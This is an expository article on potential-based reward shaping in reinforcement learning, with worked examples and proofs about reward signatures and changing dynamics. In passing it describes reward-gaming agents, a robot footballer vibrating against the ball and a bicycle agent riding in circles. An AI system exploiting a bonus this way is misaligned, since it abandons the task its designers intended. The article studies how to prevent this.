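# Why potential-based reward shaping needs rewards that depend on the next state

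## Rewards, their arguments and potential-based shaping

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Potential-based reward shaping adds an extra reward to each step, usually to give the agent earlier hints about where good outcomes lie, without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards have this property in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Each is the difference between a number assigned to the state the agent reaches and a number assigned to the state it leaves. A reward function that takes only the current state, or the current state and the action, generally cannot include the number for the state reached.

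### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the dynamics τ, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1. The dynamics give the probability τ(s'|s,a) of reaching each next state s' after taking action a in state s, and they depend on nothing earlier than s and a. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a requirement that the state include everything from the past that matters for the future. A terminal state leads only to itself and gives zero reward from then on, so the same notation covers tasks that end and tasks that run forever.

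A policy gives, for every state, the probability of choosing each action. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return from s onwards. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and follows the policy after that. The two satisfy a recursive relation, the Bellman equation, in which the sum runs over next states:

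Q(s,a) = Σ τ(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')]

V(s) is then the average of Q(s,a) over the actions the policy might choose. An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy.

### Four signatures

The definition above gives R three arguments, but many reward functions use fewer. A reward function's signature is the list of arguments it may depend on, and four signatures are common.

A reward R(s) depends only on the current state. In the standard maze task, as Sutton and Barto describe it, for example, the agent gets −1 for every time step before it escapes, whatever it does.

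A reward R(s,a) depends on the action as well as the state. For example, Gymnasium, a library of simulated test environments, has a task in which the agent holds a pendulum upright. The reward is minus the sum of the squared angle, 0.1 times the squared angular velocity and 0.001 times the squared torque. The angle and angular velocity are part of the state, and the torque is the action.

Rewarding distance travelled requires a reward of the form R(s,s'), since the distance depends on both the starting and ending positions. In Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, a simulated two-legged runner, the forward reward is the position after the action minus the position before it, divided by the time between actions. The full reward also subtracts a penalty for large torques, so it depends on the action too.

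The most general reward signature is R(s,a,s'), a transition reward. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot needs one. If it searches for cans when its battery is low, it may finish with some charge left and receive a reward for the cans it finds, or it may run out of power and receive −3 because someone has to rescue it. The state and action are the same in both cases, and only the next state differs.

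A reward can depend on the state alone, R(s), on the state and action, R(s, a), on the state and next state, R(s, s′), or on all three, R(s, a, s′). The last is called a transition reward and includes the others as special cases. R(s) is a special case of both R(s, a) and R(s, s′), but neither of those two contains the other. Skalse and colleagues use transition rewards throughout and note that the choice of arguments affects which transformations of a reward leave behaviour unchanged. The 1999 theorem on potential-based shaping is also stated for transition rewards.

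### A running example

All the calculations that follow use one small problem with four states, A, B, C and the terminal state T, and γ = 0.9. The agent starts in A and can choose "safe" or "risky". "Safe" gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to B. "Risky" gives a reward of 0 and leads to B or C with probability 0.5 each. B and C each have a single action, which leads to T and gives a reward of 4 from B and 6 from C.

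The Q-values at A follow directly:

- safe: 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1
- risky: 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6) = 4.5

Risky is the better action by 0.4. The rewards here fit the signature R(s,a), because risky pays 0 wherever it leads.

### Why designers add rewards, and how it goes wrong

An agent learns slowly when it is rewarded only at the end of a long task. The lecture slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) illustrate the remedy with animal training. A dog that gets a treat only for fetching slippers may never earn one, so the trainer first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up.

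An agent can also pursue the extra rewards instead of its intended task. Parr describes a robot footballer that receives a bonus for getting the ball. It vibrates against the ball to collect the bonus repeatedly and never tries to score. In the best-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle in 1998. They rewarded riding towards the goal but did not punish riding away from it, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

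In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a presentation of the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) simplifies the bicycle problem to a few positions in a row, without discounting. Every ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step to the right, a step right followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than any agent that goes to the goal. Klassen then gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and uses the change in potential as the bonus. A step right still adds 3, but a step back now subtracts 3, so the round trip earns −2, the same as without a bonus.

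### The shaping term and why it cancels

In general a potential Φ is any bounded real-valued function of the state, set to zero at terminal states. Shaping adds to each transition the term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so the new reward is

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

To see what this does to the return, add up the shaping terms over the first three steps of a trajectory, each with its discount:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

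Arriving at s₁ adds γΦ(s₁), and leaving s₁ one step later subtracts the same amount. The same happens at s₂. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first of these terms shrinks to zero as n grows, because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the trajectory ends in a terminal state, that term is zero from then on. The return therefore changes by a single quantity:

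G' = G − Φ(s₀)

This derivation uses no probabilities. The terms cancel on each trajectory, so they cancel under any dynamics. The cancellation does require that the amount credited on arrival belong to the state the agent leaves next, which is why the formula includes s'.

Taking the average over all trajectories that start with action a in state s gives

Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s),

and likewise V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Every action available in s loses the same amount, so the ranking of actions stays as it was. Skalse and colleagues prove these identities for every policy, optimal or not. It follows that shaping lowers the expected return of all policies by the same number, the average of Φ over the starting states, and a policy that falls slightly short of the optimum falls short by the same margin afterwards.

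Klassen gives a second proof for the optimal Q-function, using the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s') inside the average over next states, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem with Q − Φ in place of Q. That equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ must be the shaped problem's optimal Q-function.

The total shaping reward for going round a loop need not be zero, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, although people sometimes explain the result by claiming that it is. Take two states with potentials 0 and 10 and γ = 0.9. The step up earns a shaping reward of 9 and the step down earns −10. Starting from the lower state, the discounted total for the round trip is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Starting from the upper state, it is −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9. Although single steps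 can earn large shaping rewards, the discounted sum over the whole trajectory is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so it cannot raise its return by looping.

### The example after shaping

Now give the running example the potentials Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = 0, Φ(C) = 10 and Φ(T) = 0.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, safe | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.5 |
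| A to B, risky | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |
| A to C, risky | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| B to T | 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 4 |
| C to T | 6 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −4 |

Safe is now worth −1.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.1. Risky leads to B half the time, for a return of −2 + 0.9 × 4 = 1.6, and to C half the time, for a return of 7 + 0.9 × (−4) = 3.4, so its average return is 2.5. Both values have dropped by Φ(A) = 2, and risky is still better by 0.4.

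Shaping also changes what the reward depends on. Before shaping, the risky action in A always had the same reward. Now the reward is 7 or −2, depending on the next state, so the shaped reward, unlike the original, can't be written as R(s,a).

The potential of 10 at C is a poor estimate of C's optimal value of 6. This doesn't change the optimal policy, though it may affect how fast an agent finds it. Parr warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration, and both he and Klassen recommend a potential close to the optimal value function. With the exact optimal values as potentials (4.5 at A, 4 at B, 6 at C), the shaped value of every state is zero. The immediate reward then averages 0 for risky and −0.4 for safe, so an agent that looks only one step ahead chooses correctly. Nobody has the exact values before solving the problem, but Ng and colleagues report that rough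 estimates built from distances or subgoals can cut learning time substantially when used as potentials.

### The theorem and its condition

The telescoping argument proves one half of the 1999 theorem. Adding a shaping term to the reward does not change the optimal policies, whatever the dynamics and the original reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If no potential can produce the added reward F(s,a,s'), then there exist dynamics and an original reward for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, restates the theorem this way, and *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) says that the two sets of optimal policies share no member.

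In problems with a terminal state T, a shaping reward F that depends on the action can change which action is better. Suppose that, for some states s and s', F is larger by d for action a than for action b. If both actions lead from s to s' with certainty and the original reward favours b by d/2, adding F changes the better action from b to a.

Suppose instead that F depends only on s and s'. Since Φ(T) is zero, a step straight from s to T would have to carry the shaping term −Φ(s), so the only potential that could possibly work is Φ(s) = −F(s,T). If F is not the shaping term of this potential, the formula fails for some pair of states s and s'. Give the agent two routes from s to T, one direct and one through s'. F adds −Φ(s) to the return of the direct route and F(s,s') − γΦ(s') to the other. The two amounts are equal only when F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is the equation that fails.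 One route therefore gets an advantage it did not have before, and an original reward that favours the other route by half that advantage produces the reversal. (If s' is s itself, the second route consists of staying in s forever, and the comparison comes out the same.)

Adding 1 to every reward in a task that never ends does not change how policies rank. This is not a counterexample to the converse, because a constant bonus is a difference of potentials, as Gleave and colleagues note. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state gives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the ranking, but the converse covers only additions.

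The converse is conditional. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, other changes may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". In the running example, no potential can produce a bonus of 0.3 for choosing safe, because safe and risky can both lead from A to B and only safe gets the bonus. But the bonus does no harm here, because it raises safe only from 4.1 to 4.4, and risky is still better at 4.5.

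Suppose the dynamics change slightly, so that risky reaches C with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5. Without the bonus, risky is worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6) = 4.32 and remains the better choice. With the bonus, safe becomes the better choice, at 4.4. With the shaping term from the table instead, risky remains the better choice, at 2.32 compared with 2.1 for safe.

So a bonus that no potential can produce may still be safe if the designer knows the environment and is sure it won't change. Bahrpeyma notes that readers sometimes take the theorem to require every useful bonus to be potential-based, when it shows only that other forms aren't guaranteed to be safe under all dynamics. Researchers have since found wider classes of harmless bonuses by assuming more about the bonus itself, largely because bonuses that encourage exploration are seldom differences of potentials.

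## Testing whether a shaping term fits a given signature

If a designer does not know the dynamics and wants a bonus that is certain to be harmless, the designer has to add a shaping term. Many reward functions store one number per state, or per state and action, so the shaping term may not fit.

Whether a reward keeps its signature after shaping depends only on the shaping term. If the reward has the form R(s,a) both before and after shaping, then the shaping term, which is the difference between the two, also has that form. The same is true of every other signature.

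### Why R(s,a) cannot hold the term

Suppose some function f(s,a) equals the shaping term for every state, action and next state:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = f(s,a)

Keep s and a the same and compare two next states, x and y. The right-hand side does not change, so γΦ(x) − Φ(s) = γΦ(y) − Φ(s), and therefore Φ(x) = Φ(y). Since x and y can be any two states, Φ has the same value k everywhere, and

f(s,a) = γk − k = (γ − 1)k.

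The only shaping terms that fit R(s,a) are therefore constants, such as a bonus of 1 per step. If the task has a terminal state, nonzero constants are ruled out too, because Φ is zero there and so k must be zero. This makes sense because a bonus of 1 per step would reward the agent for delaying the end of the task.

The shaped reward in the running example did not fit because the single slot for the risky action in A would have to hold both 7 and −2.

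A reward R(s) is a special case of R(s,a), so it can't represent more than a constant either. A reward on the state entered, R(s'), depends on the next state but can't depend on the starting state, as −Φ(s) does. If γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends only on s', then any two starting states with the same s' must have the same potential, so Φ is again constant. In the running example, the steps from B to T and from C to T enter the same state, but their shaping terms are 0 and −10.

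A reward R(s,s') can represent every shaping term, because the formula uses only s and s'. Adding the action to R(s) does not help, because R(s,a) lacks the next state. The original reward may still depend on the action. In the running example, going from A to B earns 0.5 with the safe action and 0 with the risky one, so the shaped reward needs s, a and s'.

### The smallest closed set that contains R(s,a)

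A designer who starts with R(s,a) and wants to be free to add any shaping term does not need every possible transition reward. Rewards of the following form are enough:

g(s,a) + h(s')

Here g is any function of the state and action, and h is any function of the next state. This set contains every R(s,a), since h can be zero. It is also closed under shaping, because the two parts of the shaping term can go into different functions:

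g(s,a) + h(s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [g(s,a) − Φ(s)] + [h(s') + γΦ(s')]

No smaller set will do. Given any g and h, choose the potential Φ = h/γ. Then

g(s,a) + h(s') = [g(s,a) + Φ(s)] + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

which is a state-action reward plus a shaping term. Any closed set that contains all the state-action rewards must therefore contain this reward as well. (If there is a terminal state, first subtract the constant h(T) from h and add it to g, so that Φ(T) is zero.)

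With three states, two actions and no terminal state, a transition reward has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 independent numbers. A reward R(s,a) has 6. The closed set has 8, which is 6 for g plus 3 for h, minus 1 because moving a constant from g to h does not change their sum. The count for a transition reward grows faster with the number of states than the other two. With 100 states and four actions, a transition reward has 40,000 numbers, R(s,a) has 400 and the closed set has 499.

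If the designer starts with R(s) instead, the same argument gives the set of rewards of the form u(s) + v(s'), which has 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 dimensions in the small case. Starting with R(s') gives the same set.

A transition reward has the form g(s,a) + h(s') if the difference between the rewards for reaching any two states x and y is always h(x) − h(y), whatever the previous state and action were. *Half Cheetah* passes this test because the new position can go into h, and the old position and the torque penalty into g. As long as positions stay within bounds, the calculation above then turns the task into one with a state-action reward. Instead of a reward for each metre gained, the runner gets a small reward at every step in proportion to its current position, minus the same torque penalty.

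Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot fails the test. When the robot searches with a high battery, it gets the same reward whether the battery ends up high or low. When it searches with a low battery, the reward depends on the final level, because the battery can end up high only after a rescue, which brings the −3 penalty. No single h can fit both cases, so no shaping term can turn this reward into one of the form R(s,a).

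Rewards of the form g(s,a) + h(s') also appear in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) train a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the agent's, using the score g(s,a) + γh(s') − h(s). If g and h can be any functions, these scores make up exactly the closed set above.

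### When only possible transitions count

The proof compared all pairs of next states, including ones that the agent could never reach from s. Skalse and colleagues call a transition possible if the dynamics give it a probability above zero. The agent never collects the reward for an impossible transition, so in a known environment the shaping term only has to fit on the possible ones. This makes the requirement weaker:

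| Signature | Potentials that fit if every transition counts | Potentials that fit if only possible transitions count |
|---|---|---|
| R(s) | constant | equal on all states reachable in one step from the same state, by any action |
| R(s,a) | constant | equal on all possible next states of the same state and action |
| R(s') | constant | equal on all states that can lead to the same next state |
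| R(s,s') or R(s,a,s') | all | all |

The proof for R(s,a) is the same as before, except that x and y must both be possible after taking a in s. Conversely, if all the possible next states share a potential c, the shaping term is γc − Φ(s), which R(s,a) can include. Only which transitions are possible matters, not their probabilities. If an action leads to C 99% of the time and to B 1% of the time, B and C must still have the same potential.

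If the dynamics are deterministic, each action in a given state leads to only one next state. There is no second next state to compare, so every potential fits R(s,a). Skalse and colleagues give this as the extreme case. Fu and colleagues write the resulting reward as r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s), where T(s,a) is the state that action a leads to from s.

Suppose the risky action in the running example always leads to C. The potentials from the previous section then add −2 to the safe action and 7 to the risky one, and a reward R(s,a) can store both. But the stored numbers are right only for these dynamics, as Fu and colleagues point out. If risky starts leading to B instead, its true value drops to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and safe is better at 4.1. The stored bonus is still 7, so the shaped values are 7 + 3.6 = 10.6 for risky and −1.5 + 3.6 = 2.1 for safe, and an agent that learns from this reward will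 choose the wrong action. With a transition reward, the shaping term would have changed to −2 when the agent arrived in B.

A reward R(s) depends only on the current state, so it must give the same bonus whatever the agent does in s. A potential-based bonus therefore fits this signature only if all the states the agent can move to from s have the same potential, which means the bonus cannot help the agent choose between them.

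To see this in the running example, take Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = Φ(C) = 5 and Φ(T) = 0. Every step out of A now earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and every step into T earns −5. Safe pays 3 and is worth 3 + 0.9 × (−1) = 2.1 in total. Risky pays 2.5 and is worth 2.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1) = 2.5. Risky is better by 0.4, as it should be, but safe still pays 0.5 more straight away, exactly as it did before shaping. An agent that looks one step ahead would still choose safe. (R(s,a) does no better here, because risky can lead to both B and C.)

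If one state can lead to x or y, and another can lead to y or z, then x, y and z must all have the same potential. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call two states linked if a chain of such overlaps connects them. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves a general version of the rule. If u(s) + v(s') = 0 on every possible transition, then v takes a single value on each group of linked states, because v(x) and v(y) both equal −u(s) whenever x and y can both follow s. For shaping, v(s') = γΦ(s') and u(s) = −Φ(s) − f(s), where f is the bonus that the reward has to store. A state that never follows any other state, such as A in the running example, can have any potential.

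Suppose a piece moves one square up, down, left or right on a chessboard and never leaves the board. Each move takes it from a dark square to a light one or from a light square to a dark one. A shaping term fits R(s) only if all the squares the piece can reach in one move from a given square have the same potential. All light squares must therefore share one potential, and so must all dark squares, but the two values can differ. For example, a potential of 0 on dark squares and 10 on light squares fits R(s). With γ = 0.9, the shaping term is 9 when the piece leaves a dark square and −10 when it leaves a light one, whichever way it goes.

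If the piece can also stay where it is, then from a dark square it can reach that same square or its light neighbours, so the two colours become linked and only constant potentials remain. Fu and colleagues use the same device: if the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, adding the option to stay put in every state links all of them. They want all states linked because a learned reward that depends only on the current state then can't contain any hidden shaping beyond a constant. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves the same fact by following the links one at a time, and warns that in many environments the states are not all linked this way.

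### Is the next state strictly necessary?

Two papers appear to disagree about this. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, call two rewards equivalent if, for some positive number λ and some bounded potential Φ,

R_B(s,a,s') = λR_A(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for all states, actions and next states. They then write that this form of equivalence is "only possible" for rewards that depend on (s,a,s'), and give this as a reason to study such rewards. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards on states or state-action pairs and conclude that for most MDPs shaping is "restricted, but not eliminated".

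Only rewards with both s and s' among their arguments allow every potential. The claim by Wulfe and colleagues, taken literally, is too strong. Doubling a reward R(s,a) gives an equivalent reward of the same form. So does adding a constant in a task without terminal states, an example Skalse and colleagues give. Two rewards of the form R(s,s') can also be equivalent through any potential, even though neither depends on the action.

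The rest of the disagreement is about which transitions the equation must hold for. Wulfe and colleagues require it to hold for every combination of state, action and next state. Skalse and colleagues say that the shaping terms that remain depend on the "network structure" of the MDP, meaning which states can follow which. In the deterministic version of the running example, the state-action bonus of −2 for safe and 7 for risky matches the shaping term on every possible transition, but not on the impossible transition from A to C by the safe action, where the shaping term would be 7. The bonus is therefore a shaping term only if impossible transitions are ignored. Wulfe and colleagues' stricter standard is the right one if the dynamics might change, since an impossible transition could then become possible.

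Skalse and colleagues also object that the choice of signature is usually a formality when someone is modelling a task, because adding extra states can turn any transition reward into a reward on states. One way is to let each state record how the agent got there. "C, reached from A by the risky action" is then a different state from "C" alone, and a reward R(s) can give the 7 there. Because the reward arrives one step late, it has to be 7/0.9, or about 7.8.

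This is consistent with the rule for R(s). In the enlarged problem, the shaping term comes from a new potential, which is Φ of the previous state divided by γ. All the states that can follow a given enlarged state contain the same previous state, so they have the same new potential, as the rule requires. The reward still depends on both states in the original transition, but the current enlarged state now includes them both. The drawback is a much larger state space. Skalse and colleagues add that someone learning a reward from data may have no data about the extra states, in which case the choice of signature is a real assumption about the reward.

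### Shaping as a gradient

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the role of the next state easier to see by representing the environment as a graph. Each state is a node, and each possible transition is an arrow from one node to another, labelled with its action. A potential assigns a number to every node. The shaping term, which the paper calls the gradient of the potential, assigns a number to every arrow. Apart from the discount, this number is the change in potential from the start of the arrow to its end.

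In the running example, three arrows leave A: safe to B, risky to B and risky to C. The gradient gives them −2, −2 and 7. A reward R(s) can't match these values because it must give all three arrows the same number. A reward R(s,a) can't either, because it must give the same number to the two risky arrows, whose values are −2 and 7. A reward R(s,s') can match them, since it only has to give the same number to the two arrows to B. The gradient always does this because it depends only on where an arrow starts and ends.

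A reward is called conservative if any two infinite trajectories that start in the same state have the same return, much as the work done against gravity depends only on the change in height and not on the route. Jenner and colleagues prove that the conservative rewards are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials. The telescoping sum shows that every such gradient is conservative. To prove the converse for a conservative reward F, they define Φ(s) as minus the return of any trajectory that starts in s. If the trajectory's first step goes from s to s', then −Φ(s) = F(s,a,s') − γΦ(s'), so F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

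This also gives a practical test of whether a proposed bonus is a shaping term. Jenner and colleagues compare pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end, which they call diamonds. A shaping term always gives both routes the same discounted total. In the running example, the route from A to T through B earns a shaping reward of −2 + 0.9 × 0 = −2, and the route through C earns 7 + 0.9 × (−10) = −2. The bonus of 0.3 for choosing the safe action fails the test because going to B and then to T earns 0.3 if the agent reaches B by the safe action and nothing if it reaches B by the risky one.

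Passing the test on every diamond proves that a bonus is a shaping term only if the graph has enough diamonds, meaning that any two arrows leaving the same state can continue to a common state one step later. The running example meets this condition because B and C both lead to T.

### Partly known dynamics

The converse that Ng and colleagues proved assumes a designer who knows nothing about the dynamics, so that any action might lead anywhere. Designers usually know more. In a grid world, for example, a designer may not know where the walls are or how often the agent slips, but does know that the agent can't jump from one corner to the other. This knowledge might make some bonuses that aren't potential-based safe.

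Jenner and colleagues represent what the designer knows as a list of allowed transitions. The true dynamics can give these transitions any probabilities but can't include others. They also require that the agent might have control over where it goes. If a state s can lead to either of two different states, there must be two different actions, called distinguishing actions, such that one is allowed to lead to the first state and the other to the second. They show that under this condition, a bonus preserves the optimal policies for all dynamics that fit the list only if it is the shaping term of a bounded potential.

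This proof is slightly simplified and assumes a finite number of states. It starts with an original reward of zero, which makes every policy optimal. Every policy must then remain optimal when the bonus F is the only reward, so F can't depend on the action, for the same reason as in the original converse.

Next, we pick one allowed next state for each state, which fixes a single route from every state. We then change the pick at one state. Because of the distinguishing actions, some dynamics let the agent choose between the old route and the new one. Both choices must be optimal, so the change does not affect the return from any state. Changing the picks one state at a time shows that all such routes from a given state have the same return. Using the negative of this return as the potential gives F as a shaping term, as it did for conservative rewards.

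The condition rules out some cases. If the agent has only one action in A, and chance decides between B and C, a bonus for reaching C can't make the agent choose wrongly in A. Such a bonus is harmless even if no potential can produce it. Jenner and colleagues leave open whether a weaker condition than theirs would be enough.

The running example satisfies the condition because safe can lead to B and risky can lead to C. So if a designer knows which transitions are possible but not how often risky leads to C, only shaping terms are certain to be harmless. The bonus of 0.3 for safe is not a shaping term. If the reward must also have the form R(s,a), B and C need the same potential. The designer can then add one amount to both actions in A and another to the final step from both B and C, but neither bonus will help the agent choose between safe and risky.

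## Putting shaping into a state-action reward for one environment

A reward of the form R(s,a) can't hold a shaping term that depends on where the agent lands, but it can hold the term's average over next states. A designer who knows the dynamics τ can compute this average in advance for each state and action:

γ Σ τ(s'|s,a)Φ(s') − Φ(s)

This quantity is the expected shaping. Adding it to R(s,a) gives a new state-action reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the old one, as long as the agent stays in the environment that τ describes.

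### Why the average is enough

Take any policy and write its Bellman equation with the transition-shaped reward R':

Q'(s,a) = Σ τ(s'|s,a)R'(s,a,s') + γ Σ τ(s'|s,a)V'(s')

The reward enters this equation only through its average over next states. If the designer replaces R'(s,a,s') with that average, the equation stays the same, and so does its only solution. The result for transition rewards therefore carries over. Q'(s,a) is still Q(s,a) − Φ(s), and the expected return of every policy still falls by the average of Φ over the starting states. (If the original reward also depends on the next state, the designer averages it in the same way.)

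In the running example, only the risky action needs averaging. Its shaped reward was −2 on reaching B and 7 on reaching C, each with probability 0.5, so the averaged reward is 2.5. The other rewards don't change, including 4 for leaving B and −4 for leaving C. The safe action is therefore still worth 2.1, and the risky action is worth 2.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4)) = 2.5, the same as with the transition reward.

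The returns of single trajectories do change. The table shows the return after choosing risky, depending on where the agent lands.

| Risky leads to | No shaping | Transition-shaped | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3.6 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| C | 5.4 | 3.4 | −1.1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The transition reward lowers both returns by 2, which leaves the gap between them at 1.8. The averaged reward widens the gap to 7.2 and reverses it, so anyone using it to compare these two trajectories would wrongly rank the one through B above the one through C. The expected values are still right, but an agent that estimates them from sampled returns has noisier data to learn from.

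### S'-redistribution

Averaging is a special case of a transformation that Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution. One reward is an S'-redistribution of another under τ if both have the same average over next states for every state and action. The averaged reward for risky is 2.5 wherever the agent lands, and the original rewards of −2 and 7 also average 2.5. Rewards of 5 for B and 0 for C would also qualify, as would 105 and −100. The reward for an impossible transition can be anything, because it has zero weight in the average.

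Skalse and colleagues prove that a policy has the same Q-function under two rewards exactly when each reward is an S'-redistribution of the other. One direction follows from the Bellman equation above. For the other, suppose the policy has the same Q-function under both rewards. Since the policy is also the same, V is the same, so by the Bellman equation both rewards have the same average over next states, Q(s,a) − γ Σ τ(s'|s,a)V(s').

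Averaging a state-action reward over next states leaves it unchanged, so only one state-action reward can have a given Q-function. A designer who wants a reward R(s,a) to produce the values Q − Φ therefore has to use the shaping term's expected value over next states. In a deterministic environment, this expected value equals the shaping term on every possible transition.

### When a reward on states can hold the average

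A reward R(s) can include the expected shaping only if the average potential of the next state, Σ τ(s'|s,a)Φ(s'), is the same for every action available in s.

In the running example, safe leads to an average potential of Φ(B) and risky to 0.5Φ(B) + 0.5Φ(C). These are equal only if Φ(B) = Φ(C), which is also the condition for an exact fit. In other problems, the average shaping term can be easier to fit than the term itself. Suppose safe led to a new state D with a potential of 5, while B and C kept their potentials of 0 and 10. Both actions would then lead to an average potential of 5, so R(A) could include a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. An exact fit would still require B, C and D to have the same potential.

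A fit like this depends on the exact probabilities. If risky reached C with probability 0.6, its average would be 6 and the bonus would no longer fit. If the potential is the optimal value function, the bonus fits only in states where the choice of action doesn't matter. This is because, with a reward R(s), the optimal Q-values of two actions in the same state differ only through the average optimal value of the next state, so actions with equal averages are equally good.

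### When the dynamics change

Suppose the designer has stored the averaged reward, and risky then starts to reach C with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5. Without shaping, safe is still worth 4.1, but risky is now worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6) = 3.78, so safe has become the better action.

The transition-shaped reward still ranks the actions correctly. Safe is worth 2.1, and risky is worth 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 3.4 = 1.78. Both are 2 below their unshaped values, as before.

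With the stored reward, risky still gives an immediate reward of 2.5, so its value is 2.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−4)) = 5.38. Safe has a value of 2.1, so an agent that learns from the stored reward chooses risky, which is now the wrong action.

| Probability that risky reaches C | No shaping (safe, risky) | Transition-shaped (safe, risky) | Stored average (safe, risky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1, 3.78 | 2.1, 1.78 | 2.1, 5.38 |
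| 0.5 | 4.1, 4.5 | 2.1, 2.5 | 2.1, 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.1, 5.22 | 2.1, 3.22 | 2.1, −0.38 |

The stored reward also fails when risky becomes more likely to reach C. At a probability of 0.9, risky is clearly the better action, but its value under the stored reward has dropped below zero. Leaving C still subtracts 10 in shaping, and the bonus for choosing risky no longer rises to offset the more frequent visits. The stored value of risky therefore falls as the probability rises, even though its true value increases. The stored reward makes the right action optimal only when this probability is between about 0.28 and 0.56.

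The size of the error at a single step is easy to calculate. If the dynamics change from τ to τ', the stored reward for an action is too high by

γ Σ [τ(s'|s,a) − τ'(s'|s,a)]Φ(s')

When the probability falls to 0.1, the average potential after risky drops from 5 to 1, so the error is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, the gap between 5.38 and 1.78. In general, the error at one step is at most γ times the range of the potentials times the probability that has moved between next states. Here that limit is also 0.9 × 10 × 0.4 = 3.6. In a longer task, errors from several steps can add up.

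The same formula applies when the designer has merely misestimated the dynamics. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the designer's estimate is 0.45. The stored reward for risky is then 0.9 × 4.5 − 2 = 2.05. Its total value is also 2.05, because the later rewards of 4 and −4 cancel on average. Safe is worth 2.1, so an error of five percentage points is enough to reverse the choice. The same error would have less effect if the potentials had a smaller range.

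Better potentials don't solve the problem. If the potentials are the exact optimal values under the old dynamics, the averaged rewards are −0.4 for safe and 0 for risky, and the reward for leaving B or C is 0. An agent trained on these rewards chooses risky no matter how rarely that action leads to C, because only the two rewards at A reflect the values of B and C, and those rewards were computed from the old dynamics.

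If the transition probabilities change, a designer who keeps Φ in a separate table can recompute the averages, but first has to notice the change and estimate the new probabilities. A transition reward requires neither step, because it uses the potential of the state the agent actually reaches.

### How far redistribution can go wrong

The expected shaping is one of many redistributions, and others can cause much larger errors. In the unshaped example, we could add a reward of 10 when risky reaches B and −10 when it reaches C. Under the old dynamics these rewards average zero, so every Q-value stays the same. Under the new dynamics they average 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so risky appears to be worth 11.78 instead of 3.78. With the two signs swapped, it appears to be worth −4.22.

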